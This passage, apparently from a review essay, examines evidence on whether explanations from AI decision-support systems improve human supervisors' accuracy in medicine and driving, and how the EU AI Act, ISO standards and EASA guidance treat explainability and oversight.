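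Reviews of many experiments find that explanations bring small average benefits. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but they outperformed people who had AI advice alone by only 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person given advice with explanations would beat a random person given advice alone about 52.5 per cent of the time.

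Even that estimate may be too high. The benefit was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with the lowest. Haag found no significant difference between feature scores, counterfactuals and similar examples. All the studies measured accuracy on classification tasks, so the result may not apply to other kinds of work.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a more favourable result from 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents found and analysed. AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation. The difference was statistically clear (p = 0.002), but those experiments may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. They also found that teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone, so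 adding a human supervisor does not automatically make a system more reliable.

Explanations have had mixed results in medicine. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, covers 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. They improved it in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

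Some positive results provide little evidence about whether explanations help people catch AI errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions, but its participants received only correct advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* is more relevant because it includes tasks where both the AI and unaided readers of radiology reports were wrong. On those tasks, the readers moved to the right answer after seeing explanations of the AI's wrong predictions. Explanations can therefore help people reject errors, but the other experiments suggest that engineers should test for this benefit rather than assume it.

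### Plausible but wrong explanations

An explanation usually supports the answer it comes with. Suppose the ventilator network wrongly predicts that a patient is ready, and the explanation lists sedation, oxygen and airway pressure as the main factors. A correct prediction might come with the same list, so the doctor cannot use it to tell whether the prediction is right.

Fluent text can make this problem worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, summarises a 2025 study by Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison in which incorrect explanations damaged people's own reasoning and knowledge of the task. A supervisor who learns a false rule from an incorrect explanation might apply it to later cases.

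Explaining the AI's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares types of explanation, including one that described uncertainty, and finds no significant difference in how often people followed wrong advice. Still, one participant reported sometimes spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations.

An explanation is more likely to expose an error if it contains something the supervisor can check independently. A driver can check "an object 20 metres ahead on the left" by looking there, and a clinician who has the scan can check the tissue map against it. A list of important factors gives them much less to check.

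Asking supervisors whether they find explanations useful is not a reliable way to test whether the explanations affect their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI advice strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation did not increase its influence. The doctors' opinions of the explanations were also unrelated to whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions.

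A better test is to replace some explanations with false ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a trial of AI advice on insulin doses in which researchers shuffled the factors and their scores in the explanations for 10 cases without telling the clinicians. If clinicians are just as accurate and confident with shuffled explanations, the real ones are not helping them judge the advice.

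### Time pressure and handover

Explanations take time to read. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that persuasive explanations made people rely on the AI more and made their responses slower and more variable in timing, without improving their accuracy on average. A short delay may not matter to a doctor deciding about the next hour, but a car moving at 24 metres per second travels 120 metres while its driver spends five seconds reading, twice its stopping distance in the earlier braking example.

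A driver who suddenly has to take over needs to know that the car is handing over control and where the danger is, but can learn the reasons for the network's decision later. Ward and Habli similarly distinguish between a diagnostic tool, which may need to provide an explanation for every prediction, and a self-driving car, which may need to provide one only after an incident.

For fast tasks, explanations are therefore more useful before the system goes into operation. If engineers learn that a detector depends on clear lane markings, they can tell drivers in training, or design the system to hand over control well before a road without markings. Even with an accurate explanation, a safety case that relies on a handover needs trials showing that drivers take control in time, including drivers who have had nothing to do for an hour.

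### What laws and standards require

A duty to explain a system or a decision is different from a duty to show that the system is safe. A manufacturer could explain accurately why its car hit a cyclist without having shown that the car was safe to sell.

The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of duty. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, features that help explain the output. Article 13 does not require the full rationale for every decision.

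Article 14, on human oversight, requires that supervisors be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The experiments above suggest that adding a heat map would be poor evidence that supervisors can do all this.

Neither article applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products. The Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own sector's rules.

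Other articles deal more directly with safety. Article 9 requires providers to identify risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness. Article 86 instead gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. In 2020, Ward and Habli noted a dispute over whether the EU's data protection law (GDPR) already contained such a right. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them. Such an explanation helps someone contest a refused loan, but a safety engineer can learn very little from it about how often the system fails.

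Technical standards focus on safety evidence. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on functional safety and AI, treats explainability as one of several properties that affect risk. It offers only guidance, but ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) calls for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough. Explanations can contribute to that evidence, as they did in the ventilator case.

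In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between the explanations that developers and investigators need to examine a system before and after use, and those that pilots and air traffic controllers need during operation. EASA asks applicants to decide when explanations should appear to pilots and controllers, considering how urgent the situation is. In late 2025, the agency began consulting on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.
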